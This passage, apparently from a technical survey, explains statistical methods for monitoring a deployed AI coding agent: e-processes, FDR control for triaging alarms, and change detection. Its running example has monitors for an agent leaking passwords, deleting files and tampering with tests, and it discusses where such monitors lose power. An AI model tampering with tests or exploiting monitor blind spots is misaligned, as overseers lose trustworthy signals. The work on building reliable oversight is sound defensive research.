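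The team can build one by running a test martingale against every candidate rate and removing candidates when the evidence against them reaches 100. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever removing the true rate is at most 1%. In the flag example, the bet against a candidate rate *r* is that the real rate is five times as high. After *k* flags in *n* actions, the sequence excludes every *r* for which

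$$5^k\left(\frac{1-5r}{1-r}\right)^{n-k}\ge 100.$$

This gives a lower limit for the flag rate, and the alarm goes off exactly when that limit reaches 1%. With ten flags in 200 actions, the lower limit is 1.4%. The ordinary limit for a single check would be about 2.1%, so being able to check at any time makes the estimate less precise.

Kurečka and colleagues note that one of the earlier designs, by Henzinger and colleagues, was made for this purpose. It reports a confidence sequence for how well the model predicts on average, but doesn't test whether the model is right.

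### Ten monitors at once

With ten e-processes and a 1% error budget for the session, the team can raise an alarm when any one of them reaches 1,000. Each then has at most a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so by the union bound, the chance of any false alarm in the session is at most 1%. In the flag example, the higher threshold reduces the share of violations that a monitor catches within 200 actions from 83% to 66%.

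The other way is to average the ten e-processes after every action and raise an alarm when the average reaches 100. At any stopping time, all ten are e-values, so their average is too. As with single e-values, averaging is never worse than separate thresholds, but it helps much only when several monitors react at once. For the coding agent's ten separate behaviours, the two rules would usually raise an alarm at about the same time.

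### When monitors see different information

Averaging requires each e-process to be valid at stopping times that use what all the monitors have seen, not just what its own monitor has seen.

Suppose one monitor reads the agent's log a line late. Its evidence is now 1, and the next line will either double it or reduce it to 0, with equal probability. A second monitor reads that line immediately. Someone who watches both monitors can stop at once if the line will reduce the slow monitor's evidence to 0, and wait for the evidence to double otherwise. When they stop, the slow monitor's evidence is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so it averages 1.5, above the limit of 1 for an e-process. The slow monitor's evidence is therefore an e-process for someone who sees only that monitor, but not for someone who sees both.

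Choe and Ramdas (2026), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, found the same problem in a standard test. (A filtration is the information available at each time.) They tested whether a series of zeros and ones was random, using one e-process based on the raw series and another based only on conformal p-values, which measure how unusual each new value is compared with the earlier ones. The series was random, with a 30% chance of a one each time, and the rule was to stop after five zeros in a row. Over 10,000 runs, the first process averaged 0.25 when it stopped, and the second averaged 1.39. The second is valid only for stopping rules based on its own p-values, and this rule used the raw series. The average of the two was 0.82, but it isn't guaranteed to stay below 1 under other rules.

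The coding agent's monitors could easily have this problem. The password monitor might flag at most 1% of harmless actions given its own past flags, but 20% of the harmless actions that come right after a flag from the file monitor. Its bets would then be fair given its own history but not given the history of both monitors.

The rule with a threshold of 1,000 for each monitor is still safe. Ville's inequality limits the probability that a monitor's evidence *ever* reaches 1,000, and extra information about when to stop can't change whether that happens. For the same reason, a running p-value (1 divided by the highest evidence so far) that is valid with one monitor's information is also valid with information from all the monitors. In the log example, the slow monitor's evidence reaches 2 with probability at most one half, regardless of which monitors' information is used to decide when to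 stop.

#### Adjust, then combine

Choe and Ramdas use this property of p-values to repair the average. For each process with narrower information, the team takes the highest value so far, turns it into a running p-value, and converts that back into an e-value. One suitable conversion is the average over all κ from the earlier table of p-values. In terms of the highest evidence *h*, it gives

$$A(h)=\frac{h-1-\ln h}{(\ln h)^2}.$$

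The adjusted processes are valid with everyone's information, so the team can average them with the others. In the example with five zeros, adjustment reduced the second process's average from 1.39 to 0.60.

The cost is considerable:

| Highest evidence so far | After adjustment |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 118 |
| 100,000 | 754 |

Choe and Ramdas measured the effect on series whose rate of ones switched back and forth every 100 steps. In the worst case, the adjusted average detected the changes in 65% of runs, compared with 84% for the plain average, which isn't valid. For larger changes, both averages detected them in every run. One benefit of adjustment is that the evidence stays at its peak instead of shrinking when the series returns to normal.

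If all ten of the coding agent's processes needed adjustment, a single monitor would have to reach about 140,000 to bring the average to 100. Separate thresholds of 1,000 are clearly better if the team only wants an alarm. Adjustment makes sense when the team needs a valid running e-value, for instance to decide between pausing and locking an account after seeing the evidence.

The team can sometimes avoid the problem more easily. It can design each monitor's bets to be fair given what all ten monitors have seen, which requires calibration data from all of them on the same sessions. If the only difference is a delay, it can wait for the slow monitor to catch up before reading the average. In the log example, the evidence after one more line is 2 or 0, which averages 1 again. Choe and Ramdas describe waiting in this way for forecasts whose outcomes arrive several steps later. Waiting works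 well for a report at the end of a session, but an alarm that has to wait for the log may come after the agent has deleted the files.

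## Deciding which of many alarms to investigate

The decision to pause a session has to be made at once, but a reviewer who goes through finished sessions can consider a whole day's evidence together. The coding agent runs 5,000 sessions a day, and each is checked for ten behaviours, which gives 50,000 session-and-behaviour pairs. The null hypothesis for each pair is that the behaviour is absent from the session, and triage means choosing which pairs to investigate. A false alarm at this stage takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and doesn't affect the user. The company can therefore accept some false alarms, as long as the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of selected pairs that are false alarms, stays within a limit.

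### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the FDR in 1995, together with a procedure (BH for short) that is still the usual way to limit it. For *m* p-values and a limit *a*, it has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*th smallest with *ka*/*m*.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the p-value is at or below this value.
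4. Select the *k* smallest p-values.

Suppose ten pairs have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018, 0.03, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the limit is 5%. The table shows only the first five because the other five are too large to pass under any of the methods.

| Rank | p-value | BH | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0034 |
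| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.0085 |
| Pairs selected | | 4 | 1 | 1 |

BH selects four pairs and Bonferroni selects one. Because BH uses the largest *k* that passes, a p-value can exceed its own limit and still be selected. If the smallest p-value were 0.006 instead of 0.001, Bonferroni would select nothing, but BH would still select four because the fourth p-value is below its limit of 0.020.

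A rough calculation shows why the limits grow with *k*. If BH selects *R* pairs, its cut-off is *aR*/*m*. If that cut-off were fixed in advance, at most *m* × *aR*/*m* = *aR* false alarms would pass on average, which is a share *a* of the *R* selected. This isn't a proof, because the real cut-off depends on the p-values, but Benjamini and Hochberg proved the bound for independent p-values.

The guarantee applies to the list as a whole. Software often reports an "FDR-adjusted" p-value for each case, which is the lowest limit at which the case would make the list. For the fourth pair above, this value is 0.045. Goeman (2026) warns in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* that people often misread this number as a property of the single case. A value of 0.045 doesn't mean that the fourth pair has a 4.5% chance of being a false alarm, and a reviewer who opens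 only that pair has no guarantee.

### When the p-values depend on one another

The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction divides *a* by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which makes the procedure valid under any dependence among the p-values. The divisor is 2.93 for ten p-values, which leaves only one pair in the example, and 11.4 for the coding agent's 50,000 pairs.

A team can sometimes avoid this correction. When one monitor scores many sessions against the same calibration set, its p-values are dependent because unusually high calibration scores raise all of them together. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that this is a kind of positive dependence under which BH still works. A larger p-value for one harmless session never makes larger p-values for the others less likely. The proof assumes that the sessions themselves are independent. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data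 Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) requires only that the calibration scores and the scores of the true null hypotheses be jointly exchangeable, given the scores of the other cases. In both results, the limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, as with conformal risk control.

These results don't cover ten monitors that examine the same session, because their scores can depend on one another in other ways. The team could run BH separately for each monitor. It could also calculate one joint p-value per session, from the highest converted score across all ten monitors, and use BH to choose sessions instead of pairs. Both options need a large calibration set, because a p-value from *n* calibration sessions can't be below 1/(*n* + 1). Selecting five of 5,000 sessions at a 10% limit therefore takes at least 9,999 harmless calibration sessions.

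Violating the dependence condition may do little harm in practice. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) gives an example with correlated, normally distributed data where BH slightly exceeds its limit, and searches of related models found similarly small excesses. The example uses two-sided tests, which react to both unusually high and unusually low values, whereas monitors normally react only to high scores.

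### The same procedure with e-values

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) adapts BH to e-values. The procedure, e-BH, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th is at least *m*/(*ka*), and selects the top *k*. For the earlier e-values of 90, 60, 1, 1 and 1 and a 5% limit, the first three thresholds are 100, 50 and 33. The second e-value, 60, is the last to meet its threshold, so e-BH selects both the password leak and the deleted files, even though 90 is below the first threshold. Closed testing, which limits the chance of even one false report, could confirm only the password leak.

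The proof that e-BH limits the FDR is short. Suppose it selects *R* pairs. Each false alarm among them adds 1/*R* to the false share. Its e-value $e_i$ is at least *m*/(*aR*), so 1/*R* is at most $a e_i/m$. Adding up over the set *N* of all pairs whose behaviour is absent gives

$$\text{FDR}\;\le\;E\Big[\sum_{i\in N}\frac{a\,e_i}{m}\Big]=\frac{a}{m}\sum_{i\in N}E[e_i]\;\le\;a.$$

The random number *R* has disappeared, and expectations add under any dependence, so e-BH needs no correction.

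The e-BH procedure tends to select less than BH. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that its actual FDR is often far below the limit. Suppose one of the coding agent's 50,000 pairs is a violation, the limit is 10%, and no other pair that day is extreme. In the normal model with a shift of 3.93, BH would select the violation about 25% of the time. With likelihood ratios as e-values, e-BH would select it only if its e-value reached 500,000, which would happen about 8% of the time.

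### Improvements from closed testing

Since 2025, statisticians have improved these procedures by extending closed testing to the FDR. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) introduces a closed version of e-BH. For every group of pairs, the procedure computes the share of the list that would be false if exactly that group's behaviours were absent. It requires the group's average e-value to be at least that share divided by *a*.

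The paper's example has e-values of 60, 39 and 11 and a 5% limit on the expected share of false alarms among those selected. Ordinary e-BH selects the first two (the paper says one, but 39 is above the threshold of 30). The closed version selects all three, even though 11 would be too low for an alarm in a single test. If only the third alarm is false, a third of the list is false, so its e-value has to reach only 20/3, or about 6.7. By Markov's inequality, a false alarm's e-value reaches that level at most 15% of the time, so the expected false share is at most a third of 15%, or 5%.

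*Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) does the same for the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, and Goeman does it for BH. The closed procedures never select fewer cases than the originals. On the three largest of six standard datasets, with 4,289 to 7,128 hypotheses each, the closed Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure selected 5% to 12% more cases at a 5% limit, and closed BH selected 2% to 5% more.

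For the coding agent, closed BH would bring almost no improvement. Goeman proves that the improvement is negligible when the number of selected cases is below the square root of the number of hypotheses. For 50,000 pairs, that square root is about 224, and the agent has only five violations a day.

### Alarms that arrive in a stream

BH needs all the p-values before it can select any alarms. If reviewers start work in the morning, they have to decide whether to investigate each alarm before they have the afternoon's p-values.

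Alpha-investing, the first solution, treats the FDR limit *a* as a budget. Each test uses some of it, and each selection adds more for later tests. In a version called LORD++, the p-value limits used so far may never add up to more than *a* times the number of selections (or *a*, if there are none yet). If *a* is 10% and there are five selections, the p-value limits for a day's 50,000 tests can therefore average at most 0.001%. *e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains that LORD++ needs independent or positively dependent p-values. The budget can also nearly run out during a long stretch without selections, a problem known as alpha-death.

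The standard method under arbitrary dependence is e-LOND. Before the stream starts, the team gives each test *t* a share $g_t$ of the budget, with shares that add up to at most 1. If the method has made $R_{t-1}$ selections so far, it selects case *t* when

$$e_t\ge\frac{1}{a\,g_t\,(R_{t-1}+1)}.$$

The choice of shares greatly affects how large an e-value a pair needs. Suppose e-LOND has a 10% limit and has already selected four pairs when it reaches pair 50,000. With equal shares for 50,000 tests, that pair needs an e-value of 100,000. With shares of 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)), which allow an endless stream, it needs an e-value of 5 billion. A company that roughly knows its daily traffic would do better to start a new stream each day, though the guarantee then covers each day separately.

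Because e-LOND can't select a case it has already passed over, it may miss cases that e-BH would select. With the same five e-values, equal shares and a 5% limit, the password leak has an e-value of 90, below the threshold of 100. The threshold is still 100 when the deleted files arrive, because nothing has been selected, and their e-value is only 60. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2026) solves this with online e-BH, which can add earlier cases to the list. After each arrival, it finds the largest *k* such that at least *k* of the e-values so far satisfy $e_i\ge 1/(k\,a\,g_i)$. When the deleted files arrive, both e-values exceed 50, the threshold for *k* = 2, so it selects both cases.

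Online e-BH never removes a case after selecting it. Rerunning ordinary e-BH on all the alarms so far could remove one, because its thresholds rise as the number of tests grows. A late selection can't help block an action, but it is still useful for an investigation, since the company can change a leaked password the next day.

#### Recent gains

Zhang and colleagues propose e-LORD, which allocates a chosen fraction of the remaining budget to each test and can change that fraction in response to earlier results. It needs e-values that remain valid given all earlier decisions, a stronger condition than e-LOND requires.

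*Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) gives two methods that improve e-LOND without adding conditions. One is a closed version. The other, "donation" e-LOND, passes unused evidence from earlier cases to the current one. A selected case can donate some of the amount by which its e-value exceeded what selection required, and an unselected case can donate up to 1.

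In simulated streams of 200 correlated tests, with a shift of three standard deviations for the real signals and a 10% limit, both methods found more signals than e-LOND over 200 runs. The closed version gained most when signals were common, but its computing time grew from milliseconds to about an hour on streams of up to 3,000 tests, while donation e-LOND still took milliseconds. Only the donation method looks practical for a stream of 50,000 pairs a day.

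On records of New York taxi demand, e-LOND made 8 detections within periods that people had marked as unusual, the closed version made 10, and donation e-LOND made 16. The markings are incomplete, so these counts don't show how many other detections were false.

#### When someone chooses the time to report

A method can limit the FDR at every fixed time but not at a time someone chooses by looking at the list. Suppose that on 40% of days the first alarm is false. It is equally likely to come in any of eight working hours, and by the next hour the list also contains 99 real alarms. At any fixed hour, the chance that the list consists of one false alarm is 5%, so the FDR is about 5%. But a manager who reports the list as soon as the first alarm arrives will report an entirely false list on 40% of days.

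Fischer and colleagues distinguish three quantities. OnlineFDR is the highest FDR at any fixed time, StopFDR is the highest FDR at any stopping time, and SupFDR is the expected value of the highest false share the list ever reaches. Limiting SupFDR limits the other two. Both e-LOND and online e-BH limit SupFDR under any dependence because, as in the short proof for e-BH, the same sum of e-values bounds the list's false share at every time. Under the usual positive dependence, the online version of BH limits only OnlineFDR. Fischer and colleagues also prove that its SupFDR is at most *a*(1 + ln(1/*a*)), which turns a 5% limit into about 20%. This bound requires positive dependence only among the p-values of the true null hypotheses.

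Evidence about each session may also still be accumulating when a team chooses which alarms to investigate. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the team can apply e-BH to e-processes at a stopping time that depends on the data, and the FDR limit still holds. As with averaging, each e-process must be valid given the data all the monitors have collected.

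### Does the FDR suit safety?

An FDR limit allows more false alarms when there are more true ones, whether or not the true ones matter. Suppose the company adds an eleventh monitor for badly named files, and on one day 400 sessions contain an obvious case. Five other sessions contain a password leak. The table compares two ways to run BH at a 10% limit, in the normal model with independent scores:

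| Family | Password leaks found | False password alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Password monitor alone | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Password and file-name monitors together | 4.5 | 22 |

In the combined family, 83% of the password alarms are false, yet the FDR over the whole list is within its limit because nearly all the file-name alarms are real. A reviewer who goes straight to the password alarms because they are severe will mostly find false alarms. A different procedure can't fully solve this. Xu, Solari and colleagues cite a proof that any method which limits the FDR for every possible subset of its list must also limit the family-wise error rate (FWER), and so loses the FDR's main advantage.

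The FDR is also only an average, so a 10% limit allows a list that is completely false one day in ten and has no false alarms on the other days. This pattern is realistic when violations are rare, because every alarm on a day without violations is false.

The most serious objection to the FDR is that it ignores misses, so an empty list has an FDR of zero. In the table, using the password monitor alone gives a lower FDR but finds only 2.7 of the five leaks.

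#### Separate families and weights

If each severity level has its own family, trivial alarms can't increase the number of false severe alarms allowed. (The FDR of the combined list can then exceed 10%, but not the sum of the families' limits.) The table shows that the password monitor finds fewer leaks without the 400 file-name cases. But those cases helped only by lowering the threshold, which the company can do directly. With a fixed limit of 22 false password alarms a day, the monitor would find the same 4.5 leaks, regardless of the file-name cases.

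Raising the FDR limit for severe behaviours is less reliable. With an 80% limit and independent p-values, BH would select something on 80% of days without a leak, and it would raise about 20 false alarms per leak-free day on average. It seems better to limit the expected number of false alarms for severe violations and use the FDR only for moderate ones.

Unequal weights can favour severe behaviours within one family. Suppose the password monitor gets 40% of the weight in the five-monitor example and the other four get 15% each. Weighted e-BH then selects a password leak on its own if its e-value is at least 50, so the leak's e-value of 90 is enough. The deleted files would need 66.7 to join the list, so their 60 is no longer enough. The weights affect how easily each alarm is selected, but a false severe alarm still counts the same as a false trivial one. To count them differently, the team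 has to replace the false share with a weighted loss, such as reviewer time. The closure method of Xu, Solari and colleagues covers any non-negative loss that is zero when the list is empty or contains no false alarms.

#### Irreversible responses

The FWER is the better criterion when the response to a false alarm, such as deleting a user's account, is hard to undo. If the violations themselves are irreversible, the system must limit missed violations instead.

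With e-values, a team can use the same evidence for both kinds of response. Xu, Solari and colleagues show that the team may choose between the FDR and the FWER after seeing the results, provided both lists come from the same closed procedure. In the five-monitor example, reviewers could investigate the password leak and the deleted files under a 5% FDR limit, but take irreversible action only over the password leak, which also meets the 5% FWER limit.

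*Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) offers another alternative to an average, a lower bound on the number of real alarms in any subset that a reviewer chooses. The bounds for all subsets hold simultaneously with a stated probability. For sequential e-values of 5, 4, 0.8, 0.5 and 14, the method certifies with 95% confidence that at least two of the five alarms are real, although no e-value reaches 20 and e-BH selects nothing. It can't identify which ones are real, so the result could justify opening all five sessions, but not punishing any one user.

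### Uses with AI systems

Few published AI monitors use the false discovery rate (FDR) to choose among flagged outputs or agent sessions. The calibrated monitoring methods that Gao reviews mostly limit false alarms or an expected loss. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) uses a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure to combine several scores for one output. It guarantees a limit on the false alarm rate for that output, not on the FDR across many outputs.

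The closest uses of BH are in model audits. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* uses it to select which documents to investigate as possible training data. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) applies it to patterns in a model's errors, such as a higher error rate on one type of question. With a 10% limit, BH selected six patterns in a controlled test and none on two public benchmarks.

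*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) is closer to safety triage. It uses AI agents to look for unusual behaviours in another model, then applies e-BH to their reports with a 10% limit on the FDR. For one type of agent, the average number of reported behaviours fell from 7.5 to 3.2, and the FDR fell from 27% to 2%. As in other applications, e-BH was much stricter than the limit required. The hypotheses there concern what a model tends to do, so the result doesn't show how well e-BH would work for a company with 50,000 session-and-behaviour pairs containing five violations.

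## Monitoring with no end date

A behaviour that was rare can become common after months of normal running. An update to the underlying model might make the coding agent tamper with tests ten times as often, and the company would want to know even if its monitors already caught most of the individual sessions. To detect such a change, the company could record one figure a day for each of its ten behaviours, such as the share of sessions with a high score. The null hypothesis for a behaviour is now that its daily figures still follow the pattern of a period the company accepts as normal. An alarm reports that the pattern has changed, but doesn't pause any session. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring deployed language models in general as this kind of problem, in which a change may happen at an unknown time or never.

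### Evidence lost during the quiet period

An e-process can run indefinitely without inflating the error, but it reacts slowly to late changes. Suppose the company makes the same bet on a behaviour every day. The bet multiplies the evidence by 3 on a "high day", when the figure is in the range of the highest fifth of normal days, and by 0.5 otherwise. On a normal day the expected factor is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair (if high days don't tend to follow one another). Now suppose a change raises the chance of a high day from 20% to 60%.

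A fair bet keeps the expected evidence at 1, but typical evidence shrinks, in this case by about 28% a day. After 180 normal days it is around 10⁻²⁶. Once the behaviour changes, the evidence grows by about 47% a day, so it takes 158 days to return to 1 and another eight to reach 20, the threshold for a 5% limit. If the behaviour had changed on the first day, the evidence would have reached 20 in eight days.

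*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) noted this problem and kept the evidence from falling too far by applying a lower limit at each step. Adjusting the bets as data arrive gives only limited help. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) tested an earlier detector that learns how much to bet. It took a median of 24 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation at the start, but 216 when the shift came after 4,000 normal observations.

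### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

The classical remedy is to keep starting afresh. If $L_t$ is the factor for day *t*, two standard rules update the evidence $M_t$ as follows, starting from $M_0=0$:

$$\text{CUSUM: } M_t=L_t\max(M_{t-1},1),\qquad \text{Shiryaev–Roberts: } M_t=L_t\,(M_{t-1}+1).$$

In betting terms, as *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) explains, a new game with $1 begins every day. Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the money in all the games so far, and CUSUM takes the largest amount in any one of them. A game that began just before the change has lost almost nothing. Three normal days followed by three high ones already make a large difference:

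| Day | Factor | Ordinary e-process | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.38 | 3 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.1 | 9 | 20 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.4 | 27 | 63 |

The new dollars have a price. After *t* normal days, the Shiryaev–Roberts games have taken in *t* dollars, so their expected total is *t* instead of 1, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, built a general theory on the weaker property that remains. An e-detector is a non-negative running statistic with

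$$E[M_\tau]\le E[\tau]$$

at every stopping time τ, if nothing has changed. Both rules satisfy this, and so does any average of e-detectors.

### Average run length

The usual measure of false alarms for such rules is the average run length (ARL), the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing changes. An e-detector that raises an alarm when its statistic reaches a threshold *b* has an ARL of at least *b*. At the alarm time τ, the statistic $M_\tau$ is at least *b*, so *b* ≤ E[$M_\tau$] ≤ E[τ]. For one behaviour with a threshold of 7,300, the company would wait on average at least 7,300 days, or 20 years, for a false alarm.

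A long ARL doesn't rule out a high chance of an early false alarm, though. A rule that raises an alarm on the first day with probability one half, and otherwise waits 40 years, also has an ARL of about 20 years. E-detectors exclude such rules, because their chance of a false alarm within *t* days is at most *t*/*b*, as *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows. For a threshold of 7,300, that is 5% in the first year. The bound also holds for a horizon chosen from the data, with the horizon's expected length in place of *t*. Conversely, every alarm rule with this stronger guarantee comes from some e-detector. If a company sometimes switches the agent off, *t* can count only the days on which it collected data.

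An ARL is the average number of checks before a false alarm, which is easy to mistake for a false alarm probability. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses CUSUM to monitor companies that host open-weight language models. A provider has to pass a test before it serves users, and CUSUM then checks whether its accuracy falls. The alarm threshold is log(1/0.01), which corresponds to evidence of 100 before taking the logarithm. By the usual bound, this threshold guarantees an average of at least 100 checks before a false alarm, but it doesn't limit the chance of ever having one to 1%.

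At the same threshold, Shiryaev–Roberts raises its alarm no later than CUSUM, because a sum of non-negative numbers is at least as large as its largest term. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend it when the team has to rely on the general bound. If the team knows the distribution of normal data well enough to simulate it, CUSUM can use a much lower threshold. In a test by Dandapanthula and Ramdas with 50 data streams and a target ARL of 1,000, the general bound requires a threshold of 50,000. Simulation lowered it to about 37,000 for Shiryaev–Roberts and about 2,400 for CUSUM, and the two then detected changes almost equally fast. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, also compared them at an ARL of 1,000. CUSUM was faster in the worst case, when the change comes at the start, and Shiryaev–Roberts was faster for later changes.

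### A finite run length and a low FDR are incompatible

With ten behaviours, the company also wants to limit the errors in its reports, for instance by keeping the false discovery rate (FDR) at 5%. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that no procedure with a finite ARL can guarantee such a limit whenever someone chooses to report.

Suppose none of the ten behaviours ever changes. If the expected time to the first alarm is finite, an alarm is certain to come eventually. If a manager waits for it and then reports, every entry in the report will be false. The report's FDR and family-wise error rate (FWER) are therefore both 1.

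The proof assumes nothing about how the procedure works, so a better algorithm can't avoid the result. Raising the ARL from 20 years to 2,000 doesn't help, because the manager only has to wait longer. The two criteria conflict because a finite ARL means that a false alarm is certain in the long run, whereas an FDR or FWER limit below 1 at every stopping time requires some chance that there is never a false alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) makes the same point for a single stream, where limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm to less than 1 makes the ARL infinite.

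A limit at each fixed date is still possible, but it gives little protection to someone who reports at the first alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested a method by Gandy and Lau that applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to CUSUM p-values at a 5% limit. When none of 100 streams changed, the method's FDR was between 4.7% and 5.4% at the three fixed times they checked, but 91% at the first report.

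### Error over patience

Their way out is to let the permitted error grow with the time spent monitoring. Error over patience (EOP) is

$$\text{EOP}=\sup_{\text{times of change}}\;\sup_{\tau}\;\frac{\text{error at }\tau}{E[\tau]},$$

where the error can be the FDR, the FWER or the per-family error rate (PFER), and τ is any stopping time with a finite expectation. If the EOP is at most *a*, the error is at most *aB* for anyone whose expected monitoring time is at most *B*. A 5% budget for a year of daily checks therefore gives *a* = 0.05/365. The manager can report at the first alarm, at the third or when the review team runs out of time, as long as it happens within the year.

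Two procedures achieve this. Both run one e-detector for each of the *m* behaviours:

- **e-d-Bonferroni** reports every behaviour whose evidence is at least *m*/*a*. It limits the EOP for the PFER, and therefore for the FWER and FDR too.
- **e-d-BH** applies the e-BH rule to the e-detectors, so *r* behaviours reported together each need evidence of at least *m*/(*ar*). It limits the EOP for the FDR.

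The proof for e-d-BH is the earlier one for e-BH, with one difference. The false share is again at most *a*/*m* times the total evidence for the unchanged behaviours, but an e-detector's expected value can be as large as the expected number of days before its behaviour changed, instead of 1. This gives

$$\text{FDR at }\tau\;\le\;\frac{a}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m E[\text{normal days for behaviour } i \text{ up to } \tau]\;\le\;a\,E[\tau].$$

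The behaviours can depend on one another, provided each e-detector is valid given what all ten monitors have seen.

For the coding agent, *m*/*a* is 10 × 365/0.05 = 73,000:

| Behaviours reported together | Evidence each needs, e-d-BH | Evidence each needs, e-d-Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73,000 | 73,000 |
| 2 | 36,500 | 73,000 |
| 5 | 14,600 | 73,000 |
| 10 | 7,300 | 73,000 |

Evidence grows exponentially after a change, so with the daily bet from before, it reaches 73,000 in about 29 days and 7,300 in about 23, whether the change comes in the first week or the eleventh month. Smaller changes take disproportionately longer to detect. For normally distributed data, halving the size of the shift roughly quadruples the delay.

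The guarantee also limits false alarms after some behaviours have really changed. Suppose the company acts only when five behaviours are on the list at once, and no more than two ever change. At least three of the five entries are then false, so the expected wait for such a list is at least 0.6 × 7,300 = 4,380 days, or 12 years, with e-d-BH and at least 60 years with e-d-Bonferroni. The guaranteed wait is shorter with e-d-BH because real changes lower its threshold for the other behaviours. If nine behaviours had changed, the guaranteed average wait for a false report on the tenth would be two years with e-d-BH and 20 with e-d-Bonferroni.

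The error bound is a rate, so it weakens the longer monitoring continues. With the same thresholds, the bound on the FDR is 10% over two years and reaches 100% after 20 years, at which point it is uninformative. A budget for ten years would need a threshold of 730,000, which adds only about six days to the delay.

### How the procedures perform

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent streams of normally distributed data over 400 observations, with a 5% budget for the whole period. The thresholds were therefore 800,000 for e-d-Bonferroni and 800,000/*r* for e-d-BH. In most runs, some streams shifted by half a standard deviation at observation 101 or 251. Each method stopped at its first report. The table gives the results over 3,000 runs, with 50 streams changing in every column but the first. The delays exclude runs with a report before the change.

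| Method | FDR, no changes | FDR, change at 251 | Real changes in first report, change at 251 | Delay, change at 101 | Delay, change at 251 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 2.7% | 2.1% | 2.0 | 29 | 29 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.1 | 30 | 30 |
| Gandy–Lau, 5% at each time | 91% | 82% | 0.6 | 12 | 12 |
| Gandy–Lau, 5% divided by 400 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8 | 38 | 39 |
| MD-FDR (Bayesian) | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1.8 | 27 | 33 |
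| Posterior LFDR (Bayesian) | 95% | 92% | 0.1 | 9 | 14 |

The fast methods are fast mainly because they allow far more errors at the first report. With its limit divided by 400, the Gandy–Lau method also allows reporting at any time within the period, so it is the fairest comparison for e-d-BH. This adjusted method made fewer errors than e-d-BH but took about nine observations longer. With only ten changed streams, e-d-BH took 41 observations and the adjusted method took 51 or 52.

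The two Bayesian methods rely on an assumption about when changes happen, and that assumption was wrong for the results in the table. When the simulation generated changes exactly as they assume, posterior LFDR made its report 26 observations after the first change, with an FDR of 3.8%. In the same test, e-d-BH took 53 observations but made no false reports in 3,000 runs. A company that knows when its models are likely to change, for instance because the supplier announces updates, could benefit from a Bayesian method, but few companies will know this as precisely as in this test.

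The first report contains only about two of the 50 changes, so a second experiment measured how long it took to have 80% of them on the list at once:

| Method | Any false alarm, no changes | Delay, 10 changes | Delay, 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| Separate Shiryaev–Roberts rules, threshold 8,000 | 97% | 61 | 68 |

e-d-BH gains most over e-d-Bonferroni in this setting. The separate rules correct for monitoring over time but not for the number of streams, and they gave a false alarm in nearly every run. e-d-BH kept its advantage with heavy-tailed data and a correlation of 0.5 between streams, even though the evidence there used only the sign of each value.

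Other methods are much faster if the company only needs to know whether any stream has changed. In a test with 50 streams, 25 of which shifted by 0.4 standard deviations, the team set every method to an ARL of about 1,000. A rule that sums the logarithmic CUSUM statistics of all streams raised an alarm after 8 observations, and e-d-BH after 27. The sum combines weak evidence from many streams, but it can't identify which ones changed. After a model update that affects most behaviours slightly, the sum would be the better alarm, and the company could then use e-d-BH to choose which behaviours to investigate.

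### Rising thresholds and weighted starts

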